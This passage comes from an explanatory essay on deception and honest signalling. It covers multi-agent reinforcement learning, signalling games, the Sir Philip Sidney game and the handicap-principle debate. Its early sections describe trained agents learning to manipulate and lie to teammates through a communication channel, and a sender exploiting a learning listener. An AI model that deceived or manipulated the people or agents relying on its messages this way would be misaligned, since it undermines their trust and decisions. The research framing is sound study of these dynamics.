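The design favoured manipulation in two ways. First, the selfish agent trained against frozen teammates, which could not adapt to it. This training lasted 40 million steps in the coverage task, twice as long as the team had spent learning to cooperate. In split coverage it lasted 15 million steps, compared with the team's 2 million.

The second advantage lay in the learning rule. An ordinary selfish learner gets credit only for its own actions. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent also received credit for what its teammates did:

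gⁿ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) Aⁿ ]

Here gⁿ is the direction in which the selfish agent n adjusts its network, πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability that agent j takes the action it took, given everything the agents observed, and Aⁿ is how much better than expected agent n did. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to agent n's settings, and the sum includes every agent. If a teammate turned away from an unexplored corner and the selfish agent then did better than expected, the rule changes the selfish agent's messages to make that turn more likely next time. To apply the rule, the learning algorithm has to calculate how each teammate's network would react to a slightly different message.

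Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar term for a sender with a single listener and call the result the signalling gradient. Such rules are not deceptive in themselves, since the cooperative team learned from the same sum, with everyone's rewards in place of one agent's. The robots in Floreano's arena had no comparable access to each other's controllers, which makes their failure to evolve effective lies easier to reconcile with the selfish agent's success.

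Once the teammates could learn again, they largely recovered. In the coverage task, their average rose from 45.6 to 60.8, while the selfish agent's return fell from 103.7 to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had received without a channel. In the other two tasks, the selfish agent also ended up with less than it had received without a channel. Its behaviour suited teammates it could mislead, and it could not adjust because only the teammates were learning at this stage. Blumenkamp and Prorok left simultaneous learning to future work, so their experiment does not show which side would do better if both learned at once.

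It is also unclear how the team protected itself. The teammates may have learned to ignore the selfish agent, to correct for its lies, or to change their own code so that honest messages were easier to recognise. Lowe and colleagues' measure of causal influence would show whether the selfish agent's messages still influenced the teammates.

### A listener that keeps up

At the opposite extreme from a frozen team, the listener knows the sender's current code and can respond to it immediately. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) simulates this case with a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 whenever a student is hired. Without recommendations,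 the recruiter would hire nobody.

The professor can afford to lie only as long as the recruiter does at least as well by listening as by ignoring the letters. Suppose the professor gives the recommendation that is best for the recruiter with probability p, and otherwise the one that is best for the professor. The smallest p that keeps the recruiter listening is

p_min = (U₀ − V_S)/(V_R − V_S)

where U₀ is what the recruiter earns without letters, V_R is what it earns by following letters written in its own interest, and V_S is what it earns by following letters written in the professor's. Here these are 0, 1/3 and −1/3, so p_min is one half, and the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recruiter with other evidence is harder to exploit. If it could earn 0.2 without letters, p_min would be 0.8, and only a fifth of weak students could get a false recommendation.

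In the simulation, the professor chose a policy for 50 interactions at a time, and the recruiter saw that policy with each letter. Both learned from their rewards over 200,000 interactions. The professor settled on two policies. One recommended every strong student and 45 per cent of weak ones. The other was the same code with the two signals exchanged. It recommended no strong students and 55 per cent of weak ones, so every strong student and 45 per cent of weak ones got a letter without a recommendation. Average rewards were 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter. Under either policy, about 47 per cent of the letters that led to a job were for weak students. Even a listener who reacts without delay can therefore face a great deal of deception, as long as the signals are honest on average.

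Real learners lag behind, and how much a sender can gain from the delay depends on how they learn. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) proves a limit on this gain in terms of the listener's swap-regret, which is how much more the listener could have earned by consistently replacing one act with another, such as rejecting candidates whenever it had hired them. Let U* be the most a sender can earn by announcing its code to a listener that responds optimally (two thirds for the professor). Over T rounds, the sender's average payoff can exceed U* by at most an amount proportional to swap-regret divided by T.

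In the long run, a sender therefore cannot exploit a listener much beyond U* if the listener has no private information and its swap-regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A frozen listener never corrects its mistakes, so this limit does not protect it. Some learning rules also leave room for exploitation, and learning quickly helps a listener little if its rule keeps repeating the same kind of error. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) contains an example in which a sender does much better against a learning listener than against one that responds optimally from the start.

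### Lying, disbelief and renewed trust

If senders and listeners both keep adapting, each can undo the other's progress. When signals are honest, listeners gain by responding to them, and once listeners respond, senders gain by lying. Listeners then learn to stop responding, so lying earns nothing and honest signals can return. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) discusses a game that shows this whole sequence. The state is high with probability 0.4 and otherwise low, signals are free, and the listener earns 1 if its act fits the state. The sender prefers the act "high" in both states.

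| Behaviour | Sender's average payoff | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners ignore signals and always act "low" | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Senders are honest and listeners believe them | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Senders always signal "high" and listeners believe them | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The only equilibria are pooling ones. When listeners believe signals, an honest sender gains 0.12 by switching to always signalling "high". A listener who still believes that sender gains 0.20 by ignoring the signal.

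A small evolving population spent 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly and only 19 per cent in equilibrium. In this model, each agent sometimes sends and sometimes listens. Agents die one at a time, and newcomers usually copy a successful survivor. Very rarely, a newcomer tries a random rule, which either dies out or takes over the population. Moving from ignored signals to honest ones raises the sender's payoff by 0.40, while moving from honesty to lying raises it by only 0.12, so honest rules take over more readily than lying ones. Huttegger and colleagues note that this effect shrinks as the population grows. The effect depends on chance, because an honest signaller gains nothing until another agent responds to it.

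The sender and listener in this game still share some interests. The philosopher Elliott Wagner, who co-wrote that paper, examined a signalling game in which whatever one wins, the other loses. No equilibrium of such a game has informative signals. But under the two-population replicator dynamics, in which senders and listeners evolve separately, the populations need not reach an equilibrium. They can keep changing indefinitely within a strange attractor, never settling down or repeating themselves exactly, and along the way the signals carry varying amounts of information about the state.

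A simplified version shows where the information comes from. Take the Lewis game with two equally likely states, but let the sender win when the listener is wrong. Allow only the two codes, "1 for A" and its reverse. If x is the share of senders using the first code and y is the share of listeners reading signals by it, the replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

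When 90 per cent of senders use the first code and listeners are evenly divided, signals carry 0.53 bits of information. Listeners that use the first code do well, so they spread. Once they are the majority, senders do better with the reverse code. By the time 90 per cent of listeners use the first code, senders are evenly divided and signals carry no information. Senders then shift to the reverse code, listeners follow them, and the process repeats in the other direction until the populations are back where they began.

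The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, so the cycle neither dies out nor grows. Averaged over a full cycle, listeners are right exactly half the time, as they would be by guessing. Adapting faster does not raise this average. Listeners that adapt four times as fast as senders just swing more widely between the two codes. Signals can therefore carry information much of the time without giving either side a lasting advantage.

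With only two codes, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* uses the same game to criticise the claim that such dynamics converge because their average does. The moon's average position is near the earth, for example, but the moon keeps orbiting. The paper also shows that with arbitrarily small random disturbances, the population can drift from any mixture of strategies to any other. A researcher could therefore report honest signals, inverted signals or noise from the same simulation, depending on when they stop the run.

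*Communication and Common Interest* describes games in which signals can be informative at equilibrium even though the sender and listener rank the listener's acts in opposite orders in every state. Both can still gain, because one may care a great deal about a difference that hardly matters to the other. The paper does not extend this claim to games of total opposition, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

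Not every conflict produces an endless cycle. Among the foraging robots, selection against lighting up near food weakened as listeners paid less attention to the light. Some games with costly signals settle into a stable mixture of lying and disbelief.

### Listeners that cannot afford to stop

In those cycles, listeners could abandon a signal once it became useless. That is harder if the deceptive signal imitates something they need to recognise. *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris, 2025) describes a simulation in which five agents first learn alone to identify handwritten digits, earning a reward for the action that matches each digit. This represents an animal learning to flee from predators or pursue prey. Later, the agents also see each other's drawings, each made of two curves with random noise added. They process drawings and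 real images with the same network and cannot tell which is which.

In the adversarial version, senders get a reward for tricking receivers into acting, and receivers get a penalty for reacting to a drawing. The first drawings look like scribbles. As receivers become harder to fool, the senders' drawings improve until they are convincing replicas of digits. Spiegel and colleagues compare this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fakes while another learns to detect them.

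Here, the listeners' learning selected for better fakes and did not end the deception. A receiver that ignored everything resembling a 7 would lose the reward for recognising real sevens, so the real images keep q above zero. The receiver cannot change what a real 7 looks like, whereas the teammates in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study could in principle have changed the code they used among themselves.

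Two features of the simulation encouraged this result. Senders earned more when receivers were confident, which rewarded typical-looking digits over barely passable ones. Senders could also draw the things they were imitating. When Spiegel and colleagues switched to photographs of objects such as palm trees and rockets, the agents struggled to draw most of them convincingly with a few curves. This kind of arms race therefore requires a channel in which a sender can reproduce the real stimulus.

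In another version, the incentives changed after 300 rounds of training on manipulation. Agents began to cooperate, and a growing share of the images they saw came from each other. Their drawings gradually changed from recognisable digits into abstract symbols that still produced the right acts. A receiver that benefits from understanding a drawing will learn what it stands for, so the drawing no longer has to resemble it.

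### Imitation that starts a conversation

Copying a meaningful stimulus can also help cooperating agents. They face the opposite problem, that listeners have no reason to start responding, as in the pooling equilibria of the Lewis game. Lin and colleagues warn that when interests partly conflict, an untrained sender's random signals can destroy trust and leave listeners ignoring every signal. A listener that learns quickly may stop responding before the sender has learned anything useful.

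Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, propose a way to give the listener a reason to learn. Some of the signals it receives, such as the sound of an animal worth hunting, come from an outside source and are already informative, and the listener cannot tell them from the sender's. Once the listener has learned to respond to the outside signals, the sender can get the same response by imitating them. The outside signals must not be too frequent, though, or the sender's own signals will so rarely matter that the sender learns very slowly.

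They also calculate how hard it is for signalling to begin without such help. Suppose there are n equally likely states, and the team earns 1 if the listener identifies the state and u if the sender does something useful instead of signalling. A team that never communicates earns α = u + 1/n on average. From that starting point, selection favours signalling only if a listener that receives a signal identifies the state with probability greater than α. With four states and u = 0.5, α is 0.75, so a team that communicates with 60 per cent accuracy earns less than one that never communicates, even though perfect communication would earn 1.

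A population cannot cross that gap in small steps. If the listener responds at random, the sender and the listener must both undergo a large, favourable mutation at the same time. If the listener already responds differently to each signal, a single mutation in the sender is enough. When large mutations have a probability of 1 per cent and there are four possible responses, having such a listener makes the transition at least 400 times as likely.

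Cope and McBurney tested the idea with two agents that had to stand on the same cell as a resource to collect it. Resources sometimes emitted signals, and agents could use a turn to emit their own. An agent could sense the direction of a signal but not its source. In the evolutionary version, 7 of 10 runs failed in each condition, with and without signals that agents could imitate. Among the successful runs, those with imitation did better, but three runs per condition are weak evidence.

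With reinforcement learning on a larger grid, all the runs succeeded. The final average reward was 11.90 when agents and resources had one signal in common, 9.84 when they had none in common and 8.51 when they shared all five. Rewards varied far more between runs with no shared signals, with a standard deviation of 7.92 compared with 1.26 and 0.91 in the other two conditions. Agents that shared every signal with the resources improved earliest but had the lowest final average, apparently because they could not tell a partner from a resource. When one signal was shared, agents imitated the resources most around the time their performance began to rise, and less often once it levelled off.

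The outside signals gave listeners a head start over senders. Listeners in the adversarial drawing game had the same head start because they learned to recognise digits before any sender could draw, and senders used it to deceive them. Cope and McBurney's agents shared every reward, so both sender and listener benefited when the listener responded to an imitation. Cope and McBurney suspect that outside signals would help most if they faded once communication had begun, but they left that for later work.

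## Costly signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game

In most of the simulations described so far, signals cost nothing to send, and lying stops being worthwhile only when listeners stop responding. Many biologists have instead explained honesty by proposing that honest signals are too costly to fake. Amotz Zahavi suggested this in 1975 to explain why peacocks and other male birds grow ornaments that seem likely to shorten their lives. He argued that a long tail is a handicap only a strong male can bear, so a peahen can treat it as evidence of strength. Zahavi later applied the idea to every kind of signal and called it the handicap principle, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

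Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, find that Zahavi used "handicap" for signals that reduce survival, signals that cost more than they need to, and signals that are honest because they are costly. Darwin had already accepted that an ornament could reduce survival if it brought enough matings, so only the claims about waste and honesty were new. These remained very controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males signalled their quality honestly and at a cost. A year later, John Maynard Smith reduced the argument to a game simple enough to solve by hand. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, who, according to the story, lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water to a soldier who needed it more.

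### A child, a parent and one resource

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes the game as one between a child and its parent. The child is needy with probability p and otherwise healthy. Only the child knows its state. It can signal at a cost of c or stay silent at no cost. The parent then gives the child a resource, such as food, or keeps it.

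| | Parent gives | Parent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a needy child | 1 | 1 − a |
| Payoff of a healthy child | 1 | 1 − b |
| Payoff of the parent | 1 − d | 1 |

A needy child loses more by going without, so a is greater than b. A child that signals also loses c. Parent and child each weight the other's payoff by their relatedness, k, which replaces w in this game.

Giving costs the parent d. It is worth ka to the parent if the child is needy and kb if the child is healthy. The parent therefore does best to give to needy children only if

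a ≥ d/k ≥ b

If d/k is greater than a, the parent does best to keep the resource whatever the child's state. If d/k is less than b, the parent does best to give the resource to the child in both states. Information about the child's state is useful to the parent only when d/k is between b and a.

A needy child that obtains the resource by signalling gains a, pays c and counts the parent's loss as kd. Signalling is worthwhile for it if a is at least c + kd. A healthy child would gain only b, so it does best to stay silent if c + kd is at least b. Honest signalling is an equilibrium if the parent's condition holds and

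a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

Suppose that a = 0.9, b = 0.5, d = 0.4 and k = 0.5, and that half the children are needy. Then d/k is 0.8, which is between b and a, so the parent prefers to feed only needy children. Since kd is 0.2, honesty requires a signal cost between 0.3 and 0.7. Below 0.3, a healthy child gains by lying to a parent that believes it. The inequality for lying gives the same limit, with g = b, h = d and w = k. Above 0.7, even a needy child does better by not signalling.

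In this example, honest signals leave the parent worse off even though they give it perfect information. Without signals, the parent would keep the resource, because giving it to a child in an unknown state costs 0.4 and is worth only 0.35 on average. With honest signals at the lowest workable cost, 0.3, the parent gains 0.05 by giving to a needy child but loses 0.15, because it counts half of the child's signaling cost as its own. The net loss is 0.10 for every needy child.

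When need is common, costly signalling can leave the child worse off as well as the parent. If 80 per cent of children are needy, a parent that receives no signals does best to give to every child. The child's average payoff is then 1.30 and the parent's 1.10, each including half of the other's. Honest signalling at a cost of 0.3 lowers these payoffs to 1.00 and 1.01. Huttegger and Zollman report in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann identified such cases in 1997 and thought it odd that evolution should lead from the better state to the worse one.

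### When the signal is too cheap for honesty

Zahavi's explanation also requires costs that biologists often failed to find. Begging, for instance, has a low cost in most bird species, according to Scientific American's *Hunger Game*. Suppose, then, that c is only 0.1 in the example.

If parents respond to every signal, a healthy child gains 0.2 by lying. Healthy children therefore begin to signal, and eventually only half the signals are true. A parent gains 0.05 by giving to a needy child and loses 0.15 by giving to a healthy one, so it loses on average by responding unless at least three in four signals are true. Parents therefore begin to ignore signals. As responses become rarer, healthy children are the first to stop signalling, because the resource is worth less to them and no longer makes up for the 0.1 they lose by signalling. Signals then become more reliable, and responding benefits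 parents again.

These pressures balance in a hybrid equilibrium. Every needy child signals and so do some healthy ones, while parents respond to some signals and never to silence. Parents must be indifferent between giving and keeping when they receive a signal, which fixes the share of signals that are true:

(d − kb) / [k(a − b)] = 0.15/0.20 = 3/4

Healthy children must be indifferent between lying and silence, which fixes the probability q that a parent responds to a signal:

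q = c / (b − kd) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3

Out of six children, three are needy and signal, one is healthy and signals, and two are healthy and silent. So one third of healthy children lie. The cost c affects how often parents respond but not how many children lie. Each average payoff in the table includes half of the other party's payoff.

| Signal cost | Healthy children that lie | Signals that parents respond to | Child's payoff | Parent's payoff |
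|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signalling | – | – | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 (hybrid) | one third | one third | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 (hybrid) | one third | two thirds | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 (honest) | none | all | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 (honest) | none | all | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Doubling the cost of a signal from 0.1 to 0.2 does not reduce lying, because parents respond twice as often and the added reward offsets the added cost. Lying disappears only when the cost reaches 0.3. Parents then respond to every signal, so responses can no longer increase to offset a higher cost. The signals carry 0.46 bits of information at any cost below 0.3 and one bit above it. A researcher who raised the cost gradually and counted only lies could conclude, before reaching 0.3, that cost had no effect on honesty.

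The share of healthy children that lie depends on the parent's stakes and on how many children are needy. If giving costs the parent 0.42 instead of 0.40, the parent needs 85 per cent of signals to be true, and 18 per cent of healthy children lie. If the cost stays at 0.40 but one child in five is needy instead of one in two, one healthy child in twelve lies, although a quarter of all signals are still false.

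Parents gain nothing from responding in a hybrid equilibrium, because three gains of 0.05 exactly offset one loss of 0.15. By Searcy and Nowicki's standard, such signals are borderline honest on average. Because parents' payoffs also include part of their children's signalling costs, parents do worse than they would without signals. Children benefit from a higher signalling cost as long as it stays below 0.3, because parents respond more often and needy children gain more from those responses than they lose to the extra cost.

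### Which outcomes evolve

Honest signalling, hybrid signalling and pooling can all be equilibria, but that does not show which one a population is likely to reach. Huttegger and Zollman criticise biologists for treating proof that honest signalling is stable as an explanation of how it evolved. They report that in some versions of the game with a conflict of interest, fewer than 20 per cent of random starting populations evolved honest signalling, and pooling was more likely. Even between clones, whose interests coincide, pooling often prevents signalling if nearly all or very few children are needy.

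Kane and Zollman tested many more versions of the game. In each version, children could signal when needy, when healthy, always or never, and parents could give after a signal, after silence, always or never. Children and parents evolved as two separate populations under the replicator dynamics. Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random sets of values for a, b, c, d, k and p, keeping only values that made honest signalling an equilibrium, and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of rules. In almost half of the games, honest signalling evolved from only a tiny fraction of the starting points. It was more likely to evolve when the signal cost was low.

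They then drew 1,000 games with a hybrid equilibrium and ran them for 50,000 generations instead of 10,000, because evolution near a hybrid is slow. These populations were much more likely to reach the hybrid than those in the earlier games were to reach honesty. Hybrids evolved most readily when the signal's cost, c, was low but not close to zero. When c is close to zero, parents hardly ever respond, and the hybrid is nearly the same as a pooling equilibrium in which parents never give.

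This comparison is not quite fair, because a hybrid can exist only if a parent without information would keep the resource, and the games drawn for honest signalling had no such restriction. Some of them included parents that would give to every child without any signal, which probably made pooling easier to reach. Kane and Zollman avoided this problem in a third set of games by offering each child two signals, one costlier than the other. In the example above, these might cost 0.4 and 0.1. Each game then had both an honest equilibrium that used the costlier signal and a hybrid equilibrium that used the other. The hybrid was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games. Honesty was more likely only when the costlier signal cost very little and the other cost almost nothing.

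The simulations are strong evidence that the honest equilibrium is hard to reach in this game, but weaker evidence of how common hybrids are in nature. Kane and Zollman used random values between 0 and 1 rather than a sample of real families, and their populations were infinitely large and had no mutation. They mention that mutation made hybrids more important in a similar game. David Catteeuw and colleagues found that honest signalling was less common in finite populations, and less stable the smaller the population was.

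A population does not necessarily settle exactly at the hybrid, either. If it contains only the hybrid's four rules, the shares of liars and of responsive parents cycle around their equilibrium values indefinitely, much as in the matching-pennies game. Populations that start near the hybrid but contain other rules lose those rules and end up on similar cycles. A single snapshot may therefore show far more or far fewer liars than the formula predicts.

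In a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues, cited in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), people developed partly informative signals in a game with a hybrid equilibrium. Animals are harder to test. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Scientific American that parents sometimes ignore intense begging for up to 20 minutes and then feed the chick. The parents might partly disbelieve the begging, as in a hybrid equilibrium, or they might be waiting until the food is digested enough to regurgitate.

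### Learners with nothing to communicate

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had reinforcement learners play the game and concluded that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling. In their version, the child could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 at random, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The table gives their three settings in Kane and Zollman's notation and shows how often the learners adopted the most common rule.

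| k | a | b | d/k | Child's most common rule | Parent's most common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | never signal (83.3%) | always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.13 | never signal (46.1%) | always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | never signal (82.4%) | always give (48.2%) |

These figures come from the best-performing combination of learning settings. In the third setting, parents alternated between giving and keeping in 38.5 per cent of runs. Giving to a child not in need benefited the parents by only 0.175, compared with 0.62 in the second setting, so the learners had more difficulty telling the two acts apart.

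In all three settings, d/k is outside the range from b to a. The parent's best act is therefore the same whether the child is needy or healthy, and even a perfectly honest signal would be useless to the parent. The child also had nothing to communicate, because its state never varied within a run. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested p = 0 and p = 1, where the child is never in need or always in need, to show that p makes no difference to the results.

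The learning rule would probably have prevented honest signalling in any case. The researchers say that the parent sees the child's signal before acting. But under the rule they describe, each learner chooses its act based on what both players did in the previous round, so the parent cannot base its response on the current signal.

Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They compare the child's payoff with and without a signal while holding the parent's act constant, and find that signalling never raises that payoff. This is correct if the parent ignores signals. But an honest child signals because the signal changes what the parent does. In the example with a cost of 0.3, that change leaves a needy child 0.4 better off.

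The experiment does show that learners can come to give without a signal, which some earlier models ruled out by assumption. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compare this to primates that help care for others' young without being asked. Hamblin and Hurd, in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?*, had already used genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection, to look for alternatives to a well-known version of the game in which most signallers are honest and a few cheat. They found an equilibrium in which nobody signals and the donor always gives. A test of whether reinforcement learners can develop honest signals would have to vary the child's state within a run, use values that make the parent's best act depend on that state, and let the parent respond to the current signal.

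### The price of honesty and the price of lying

In Kane and Zollman's game, a signal costs needy and healthy children the same, so a cost high enough to deter liars also burdens honest senders. If the signal instead costs a needy child cₙ and a healthy child cₕ, then with the values used above, honesty requires only that cₙ be at most 0.7 and cₕ at least 0.3. The needy child's cost can be zero, or negative if signalling is beneficial in itself. With cₙ = 0 and cₕ = 0.3, no child bears a cost at the honest equilibrium, because healthy children never signal. The child's average payoff is then 1.15 and the parent's is 1.175, both higher than without signals.

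Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a general version of this result for signallers whose quality varies continuously. Let B(z) be a signaller's benefit from obtaining an amount z of a resource, and let ẑ be the amount that is best for the receiver to give a signaller of that quality. The researchers ask what function T, added to B, would make ẑ the best amount for the signaller too. Near ẑ, it must have the form

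T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − [½B″(ẑ) + ε](z − ẑ)² + …

The term with B′ cancels the extra benefit of asking for slightly more than ẑ. The squared term, with ε above zero, makes ẑ the signaller's best choice rather than its worst. Both terms vanish when z = ẑ, so D is the cost of an honest signal. Neither condition restricts D, so honest signals can be costly, cost-free or beneficial. If benefits and costs multiply rather than add, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be cost-free or beneficial.

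Számadó and colleagues call T a trade-off function because honesty depends on how a signaller's fitness would change if it cheated. In their view, the potential cost of cheating maintains honesty, and the cost that honest senders bear is irrelevant. They argue that all signals in Grafen's model were costly because it also assumed that larger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality male sends no signal and bears no cost. Every other male must then bear some cost. They also cite studies in which peacocks' trains did not hinder movement, and males with longer trains took off faster.

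The proof refutes the claim that honest signals must be costly. However, Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that evolution may not reach an honest equilibrium even if one exists, and that partly dishonest equilibria may also exist. Their conditions even allow signals that rise and then fall with quality, so two very different males can send the same signal. The proof also doesn't explain why faking any particular signal should be more costly than sending it honestly.

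Grafen had by then accepted much of this argument. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, agree that honest signals can have a low cost if faking them is costly enough, and they explain why faking might be so costly. Suppose that stronger birds fly best with longer tails, so tail length is already a cue to strength before any female responds to it. A weak male that grows a strong male's tail departs further from its own best length for flight than the strong male does, so it bears a greater cost.

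In their model, the fitness that males lose by signalling depends on β, the slope at which the best tail length for flight rises with quality. When females begin to prefer long tails, males grow tails longer than the best length for flight. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the excess approaches 1/β for males of high quality, and an excess of e multiplies a male's fitness by exp(−e²/2). At β = 2, a weak male loses a lot of fitness by imitating a strong one. The excess approaches 0.5, and honest males lose up to 12 per cent of their fitness. At β = 0.5, a weak male loses little by imitating a strong one, so strong males must exaggerate much more to stand out. Their excess approaches 2, and they lose up to 86 per cent of their fitness.

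Defenders of the handicap principle can therefore reasonably answer the objection that the cost to honest senders is irrelevant. This cost may not cause honesty, but the model predicts when it will be high. Számadó and colleagues accept that signals range from cost-free to costly and would extend the range to beneficial ones. The remaining dispute is largely about whether "handicap" is still a good name for a theory in which some honest signals are nearly cost-free. Penn and Számadó think it is not. They regard Grafen's 1990 model as support for a different idea, Zahavi's 1977 suggestion that males adjust their signals to the cost they can bear. Under that suggestion, selection favours efficient investment in signals, whereas the original principle required waste.

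Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, take a position between the two sides. They treat a costly signal as one part of a balanced investment. In one of their examples, a male that spends u on its signal has a mating success of 1.5u − 0.7u² and spends the rest of its resources on survival. A male must survive to mate, so fitness is closer to the product of mating success and survival than to their sum. With the product, a male with 1 unit of resources does best to spend 0.43 on the signal and a male with 2 units does best to spend 0.69, so the signal is honest. With the sum, both would spend 0.36, and the signal would reveal nothing about them. Honesty can also fail if each additional unit spent on survival brings a sufficiently larger return than the last.

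Számadó, Samu and Takács separated the cost of honesty from the cost of lying in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly assigned each sender high or low quality, and the sender chose one of two signals. Senders earned 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them a resource. Receivers earned the same amount for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Depending on the treatment, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the "high" signal, sent it for free or received 100 forints for it. The treatments also varied how much more the high signal cost than the low one: nothing, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality senders.

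When the extra cost depended on quality, 71 per cent of signals were honest, compared with 56 per cent when it was the same for everyone and 49 per cent when there was none. The price high-quality senders paid for the high signal made no significant difference. Signals were honest in 60 per cent of cases when these senders paid for it, 57 per cent when it was free and 59 per cent when they received money for it. Even in the most favourable condition, receivers judged quality correctly in only 58 per cent of cases, so the players were still far from the honest equilibrium after 20 rounds.

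The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the price of honesty varied by only 200 forints, while a low-quality sender in the most favourable condition had to pay 1,500 extra for a lie that could earn at most 1,200. A larger price for honest senders might have had a visible effect. The researchers also took the handicap principle to predict honesty even when high-quality senders paid 100 forints for either signal and low-quality senders paid nothing for either. That prediction follows from Zahavi's wording but not from Grafen's theory, which requires signalling to be relatively more expensive for low-quality senders. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the literal handicap principle, but it does not count against the version that Biernaskie and colleagues defend.

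Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi support the handicap principle by citing an experiment with blue jays, in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they cost little. Unless an experiment sets the costs of honest and dishonest signals separately, raising the cost of signalling also raises the cost of lying. The handicap principle and the theory that the cost of lying keeps signals honest therefore both predict a result like this.

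## Evolutionary simulations that vary the price of a signal

In a simulation, a modeller can set the costs of honest and false signals separately. In the earliest simulations of costly signalling, modellers gave every signal the same cost, raised it, and recorded how lying changed.

### Bluffing over food

*Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (de Bourcier and Wheeler, 1995) studies aggressive displays by placing 30 simulated animals in a square world scattered with food. An animal gains 45 units of energy from each piece of food. In each time step it loses 1 unit for staying alive, 2 for moving, and 100 if it touches another animal, which counts as a fight. It dies when its energy reaches zero and has one offspring when its energy reaches 1,000.

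Each animal has an aggression level, and the higher the level, the more likely the animal is to move towards others. An animal displays whenever another is in sight. The display exaggerates its aggression by an inherited amount between 0 and 100 per cent, and the stronger the display, the more likely other animals are to move away. A bluffer can therefore keep a feeding area to itself without fighting.

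In De Bourcier and Wheeler's simulations, when animals used 0.002 units of energy per unit of aggression displayed, those that exaggerated by more than 75 per cent were by far the most successful group in every run. When displays used 100 times more energy, at 0.2 units, animals that exaggerated by less than 50 per cent took over, though some bluffing was still advantageous. De Bourcier and Wheeler tried to get more honesty by raising the rate much further, and the whole population died out. This may be because honest displays also used a lot of energy. At the 0.2 rate and the starting aggression level of 100, a truthful display used 20 units per time step, ten times as much as moving, and the most extreme bluff used 40, twice as much as the truthful display.

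These listeners treated every display as accurate. In a second experiment, each animal also inherited a weight between 0 and 2 by which it multiplied the displays it saw, and senders could understate their aggression as well as exaggerate it. At the low price, the most successful senders displayed between 1.5 and 2 times their real aggression, and the most successful listeners multiplied what they saw by between 1.5 and 2. De Bourcier and Wheeler explain that displays were the only warning of a dangerous opponent, so a listener that ignored them would have got into harmful fights.

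When the cost of displaying was high, most of the successful senders displayed less than half their real aggression, while listeners still gave displays a weight of at least 1.5. If a sender displays half its aggression and the listener doubles it, the display has the same effect as an honest one taken at face value, at half the cost. De Bourcier and Wheeler conclude that something very like the handicap principle was at work. However, half strength and a weight of 2 were the maximums for these senders and listeners, so a typical listener probably reacted as if its opponent were less aggressive than it really was.

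The degree of exaggeration is also an imperfect measure of honesty. If every animal exaggerates by the same proportion, listeners can correct for it, much as they did in Calvano and colleagues' escalator.

### Whispers and hype

In 1984, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted that conflicts of interest make signals costly. Senders try to manipulate listeners, listeners evolve resistance, and senders answer with more extravagant displays. When both sides gain from a signal, listeners are eager to respond, so selection favours what Krebs and Dawkins called "conspiratorial whispers", signals only just strong enough to detect. Their argument was influential but had no formal model until Noble (1999) built one in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*.

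Noble's game represents a food call or an alarm call. In the food version, food is present half the time. The sender knows whether there is food and can call, and the listener can respond. Calling and responding each cost 1. If the listener responds when there is food, the sender gets P_S and the listener gets P_R, either of which can be negative. If there is no food, the listener's response does not affect the sender's payoff. Honest calling is stable only if P_S and P_R are both greater than 1, so that both sides gain after costs.

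Noble ran populations of 100 agents for 500 generations with every combination of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5. Populations that started honest stayed honest only where both senders and listeners gained. Populations that started without signals developed them in a much narrower range, when P_R was 2. At higher values, listeners did well by always responding, which left senders no reason to call. Food was there half the time, and its value more than covered the cost of responding.

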